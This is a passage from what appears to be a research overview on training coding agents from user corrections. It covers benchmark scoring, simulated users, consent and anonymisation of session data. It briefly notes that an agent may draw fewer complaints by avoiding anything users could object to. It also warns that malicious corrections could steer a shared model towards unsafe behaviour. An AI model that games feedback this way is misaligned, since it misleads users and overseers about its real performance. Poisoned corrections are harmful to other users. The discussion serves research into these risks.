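Users may complain less because the agent works better, but also because they have stopped checking or because the agent avoids anything they could object to. Wink's random assignment makes a general change in users' habits an unlikely explanation for its result, but it doesn't show that the code improved. *SWE-Together* (2026), the benchmark behind TellOnce's coding results, scores corrections separately from the code because two agents may end with similar code after very different amounts of correction. It gives explicit corrections more weight than gentle nudges.

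Simulated users make such experiments cheaper but limit what the results show. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulator with five researchers at 790 moments. It recognised 95% of the moments at which a researcher had corrected the agent, but identified the preference behind the correction only 67% of the time. Jackson and colleagues prefer live data because they find computer users much harder to simulate than computers.

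### Consent and privacy

The most useful corrections often contain private information. Dong and colleagues say that data from live sessions need rigorous anonymisation to protect users and their employers' code. Zhou and colleagues removed project names and file paths from their transcripts before labelling them. In the configuration run, the file path connects the user's complaint to step 12. If a developer deletes every path, the complaint no longer shows which edit was wrong. Replacing each path with its own code name throughout the run would hide the path and keep the connection.

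Consent also affects whose corrections enter the data. The open-source sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, for example, show little of how people correct agents inside companies. Cursor can learn from a much wider group, but Jackson and colleagues don't explain which users' sessions are used to compute the reward or how those users agreed to this use.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent, and warn that SDPO can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. A user can read and delete a correction that the agent has stored as a rule. Removing a correction's influence is much harder once a company has trained a shared model on it, and a malicious correction could then affect other users too.
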